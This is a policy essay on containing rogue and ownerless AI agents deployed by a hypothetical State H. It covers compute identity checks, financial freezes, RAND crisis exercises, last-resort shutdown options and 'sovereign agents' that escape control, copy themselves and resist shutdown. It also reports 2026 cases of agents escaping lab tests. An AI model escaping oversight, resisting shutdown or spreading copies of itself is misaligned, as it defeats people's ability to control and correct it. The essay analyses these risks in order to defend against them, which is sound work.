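If each attempt has a probability $p=0.05$ of success, a hospital that faces 100 attempts has a 99 percent chance of at least one break-in. Cutting $p$ to 0.005 still leaves a 39 percent chance. Real attempts are not independent, since fixing a flaw blocks later attempts to use it, but agents can look for new ones. Hospitals should therefore expect some break-ins and keep scanners, patient records and backups on separate networks, so that one stolen password does not give access to all of them.

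They also need a way to work without computers. In May 2021 the Conti group encrypted machines across Ireland's public health service, which shut down its whole network to stop the damage spreading. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled appointments. Conti gave up the decryption key within a week, but the service needed four months to restore all its servers. Offline backups and practice at working on paper could have made those months much safer for patients, though they would not have prevented the attack.

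Identity checks would make it harder for the agents to run copies abroad. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 proposal, recommends that cloud companies copy the checks banks make on new customers. In June, CNAS (2026) noted that American cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers' identities. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, which became known only when Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents. The new American rule on rented computing would cover H's companies only if H were under an American arms embargo.

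Freezing money matters because copies are expensive to run. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, an eight-chip server costs about $14,600 a month. Agents could pay for it by selling access to hacked organisations, but at the 2026 average price of $439 each, they would have to sell access to about 33 organisations a month. If exchanges froze half of that income, they would need about 66. The agents could run on hacked computers for free, but few of those have eight AI chips.

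Reporting is the cheapest measure and could start at once. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and it suggests that governments consider mandatory reporting. A hospital that reported stolen passwords and suspicious addresses within hours could protect the next hospital, and it would be more willing to report them if the law shielded it from lawsuits over what it disclosed.

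### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might respond to a much larger attack. Players act as the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. In the first round, someone has attacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attacks. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they do not communicate.

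Players wanted to know above all whether China was involved. If China had launched the attack, they would treat it as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening defences for essential services and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

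In the second round, every group wanted to strike back at the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines, since people might wreck equipment the country needed. They also wished they already had a team that could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China.

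About 50 people took part, only 17 of them current or former officials, and the exercises did not test whether any of their ideas would work. The most useful finding is that much depended on identifying the attacker. In the game, players learned who the attacker was after a week. With State H, the responding states know where the attacks come from but may not learn for months whether the government is directing them, so they should begin with the defences they would want in either case.

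### Three last resorts

RAND also studied what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options that might work quickly, worldwide and without other countries' help.

The most destructive is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground produces a burst of energy that can create damaging voltages in electronics below. At its strongest, the field reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection. The field is also strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. To cover even a tenth of the world's land, the United States would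 need

$$\frac{0.1\times150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}=150$$

explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would probably take this for the start of a nuclear war. The pulses might also do more damage to the power grids that people need than to the AI.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard, because most of the large companies that carry traffic between networks are probably outside the United States. The domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, looks easier to attack because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

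Physically disconnecting the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Some routes would survive, because there are more than a thousand exchange points, as well as private cables and satellites. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

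The last option is to attack the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs, and a hunter-killer AI that would find and delete the dangerous AI's copies. The hunter-killer could run on whole data centres, while its target would have only the computing power it could steal. But the hunter-killer might be too weak to win if its makers kept it under tight control, and it might become a second dangerous AI if they did not.

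In August 2003 someone released Welchia, an early attempt at helpful malware. The worm removed another worm, Blaster, and installed the Microsoft patch against it. But Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy's.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options but calls it highly speculative, and concludes that none of the three is reliable. Some of that uncertainty has shrunk since OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that AI can break into a company's network unaided, but nobody has shown that one AI can clear another out of computers around the world. The study leaves out local measures such as cutting a data centre's power, so its conclusion does not apply to a system that still depends on one site.

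### Agents without owners

H's agents would be much harder to contain if they no longer needed H. CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, examines this possibility. According to an AI-written blog summary, *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), the paper distinguishes persistent agents, which escape human control but still pursue a fixed task, from sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely.

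A minimally sovereign agent can keep itself running and change its own goals. Agents become more dangerous if they can also acquire resources, increase their numbers, coordinate, resist shutdown and improve themselves. Hayum and colleagues write that if such agents "are not already possible, they will be soon". Their evidence includes the agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in 2026, though those agents were pursuing limited tasks.

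Malware is beginning to need less human direction too. In September 2026, *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) reported the first known malicious program that directs itself without an operator. The program uses several language models to choose its next step, but nobody has confirmed its use in a real attack (Decipher, *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality*, 2026). Defenders often disable malware by cutting it off from its operator, which would not work on a program that needs no instructions.

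Hayum and colleagues want AI companies to test for sovereign capabilities, governments to require incident reports, and courts to hold people who release agents with these capabilities liable for the harm. They also propose a joint body of companies and agencies modelled on the Conficker Working Group. Conficker was a worm that infected millions of computers from late 2008 and checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions. The group predicted the addresses and registered or blocked them in advance, so the worm's makers could not use it. But millions of computers stayed infected for years, which would be more dangerous if they were running AI agents that needed no instructions.

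Liability would not reach everyone. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) argues that American law is already inadequate. H's engineers could also ignore a foreign judgment. Blame is hard to assign when an agent runs on a network with no central operator. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) warns that responsibility then spreads across designers, infrastructure providers and the people who trade with the agent, until nobody is clearly answerable.

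### Whether to accommodate them

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that agents without owners are inevitable. Some may escape from AI companies, and Ball has met people, including wealthy ones, who say they intend to release agents on purpose. No government can make every developer in the world prevent this. Ball also thinks a complete ban would backfire, much as the war on drugs did, because agents that could not earn money legally would turn to crime.

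Ball therefore proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier. Most identifiers would lead back to a human user, who would be responsible for what the agent did. An agent with no owner would have its own identifier. If it committed crimes, companies would refuse to deal with it and authorities would freeze its assets, while law-abiding agents could keep working and trading. Ball would still make it difficult for ownerless agents to buy property or operate machinery. People could still speak anonymously online, but nobody could rent large amounts of computing power anonymously.

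One reader objected that people at AI companies call the danger inevitable while they continue to create it. Another pointed out that knowing who is accountable for a decision does not show whether it was right. In practice, criminal agents would avoid registering or steal an honest agent's identifier. State H could also issue identifiers to its own agents and vouch for their good behaviour.

The comparison with drugs is weak as well. A ban on selling computing to ownerless agents would be easier to enforce than a ban on drugs, because drugs are easy to produce in many places, while few companies make the chips that large models need. An agent that obeys the law while it is weak may also stop once it has money and thousands of copies.

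Identifying agents is worthwhile even for governments that reject the rest of Ball's plan, because it would help them trace attacks and freeze funds. Governments should not let an ownerless agent earn money or rent servers unless some person or company can shut it down and agrees to pay for any harm it causes. The rule would prevent some useful work, but governments could relax it later, whereas they might be unable to take back money and computing power from agents that had already spread.

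### Very costly or impossible to stop

Gruetzemacher separates cases in which people could regain control, but only with extreme losses, from cases in which they could not regain it. In the first kind of case, responders should escalate in proportion to the danger. They might first isolate particular systems, then shut down networks and deny the AI computing power, and in the worst case shut down electricity and factories. If the AI is working against them, each step needs deliberate authorisation. If automated systems have instead run out of control together, automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock markets may be enough.

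No response plan can help in the impossible cases, so Gruetzemacher wants governments to prevent them by preparing in advance. Switches that only people can physically operate would let them shut down power stations whatever happened to the software. Robots could carry hardware that stops them from acting without authorisation. Stocks of food and medicine would reduce the harm from a shutdown and so make leaders more willing to order one. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that defences able to stop even a superintelligence would also protect against a rogue state that controlled one.

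During a crisis, officials may not know whether they can still regain control of the AI. They may abandon measures that would have worked because they wrongly think control is lost for good, or black out hospitals in a failed attempt to regain it. They should treat a case as recoverable while the AI still depends on something people can cut off, but shut down essential services only if doing so would stop the AI.

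### When living with the risk is a policy

Governments already tolerate a good deal of malicious software. The Sality network of infected computers operated for 23 years before police disrupted it (Arghire, 2026, *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted*). That was tolerable because Sality's harm stayed limited and nobody lost the ability to act against it later.

An AI might not stay limited. Suppose the number of attacks grows by a fraction $g$ each month, while better defences cut the share that succeed by a fraction $r$. If the damage from each success stays the same, total harm changes each month by a factor of

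$$(1+g)(1-r).$$

If attacks grow by 10 percent a month and their success rate falls by 5 percent a month, harm is multiplied by $1.10\times0.95=1.045$ each month and doubles in about 16 months. If chip controls hold the growth in attacks to 2 percent, the same defences bring the factor down to 0.969, and harm halves in about 22 months. Waiting is therefore a viable policy only if the growth in attacks is held down. Otherwise, it postpones the decision until the options are worse.

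A drop in harm can also be misleading, for example if agents are lying low while they copy themselves. The responding states therefore need to track whether the system is becoming harder to stop, as well as how many hospitals it attacks. Containment has failed if they can no longer stop the system without unacceptable losses, or if they call the situation stable only because they don't know what else to do.

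*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends endurance from the start. It argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster and preserving its options, however AI develops. This is sensible preparation, but a government would still have to decide when endurance had failed. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) warns that American proposals for AI kill switches leave unclear who would use them and when.

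### Holding out against State H

Tolerating State H's agents is a reasonable policy as long as they depend on its 2,000 chips and steal data without killing anyone, provided that the responding states strengthen their own defences. Those states should also pay for defences in poorer countries. If only hospitals in rich countries improve their security, the agents may move on to hospitals that cannot afford to patch their systems, and use those hospitals' computers to attack everyone else.

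Before adopting this approach, the responding states should agree on what would make them reconsider it: deaths from the attacks, a copy of the AI running outside H, a large new delivery of chips, or several months of rising harm despite better defences. Any of these should lead to an immediate meeting, with new evidence and options ready, but not to an automatic strike. H's agents might have caused a death by accident, and a copy abroad would survive the bombing of H's site.

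The offer of a freeze should stay open. Better defences would reduce what H gains from the agents, so a government that refused inspectors in the first year might accept them in the third.
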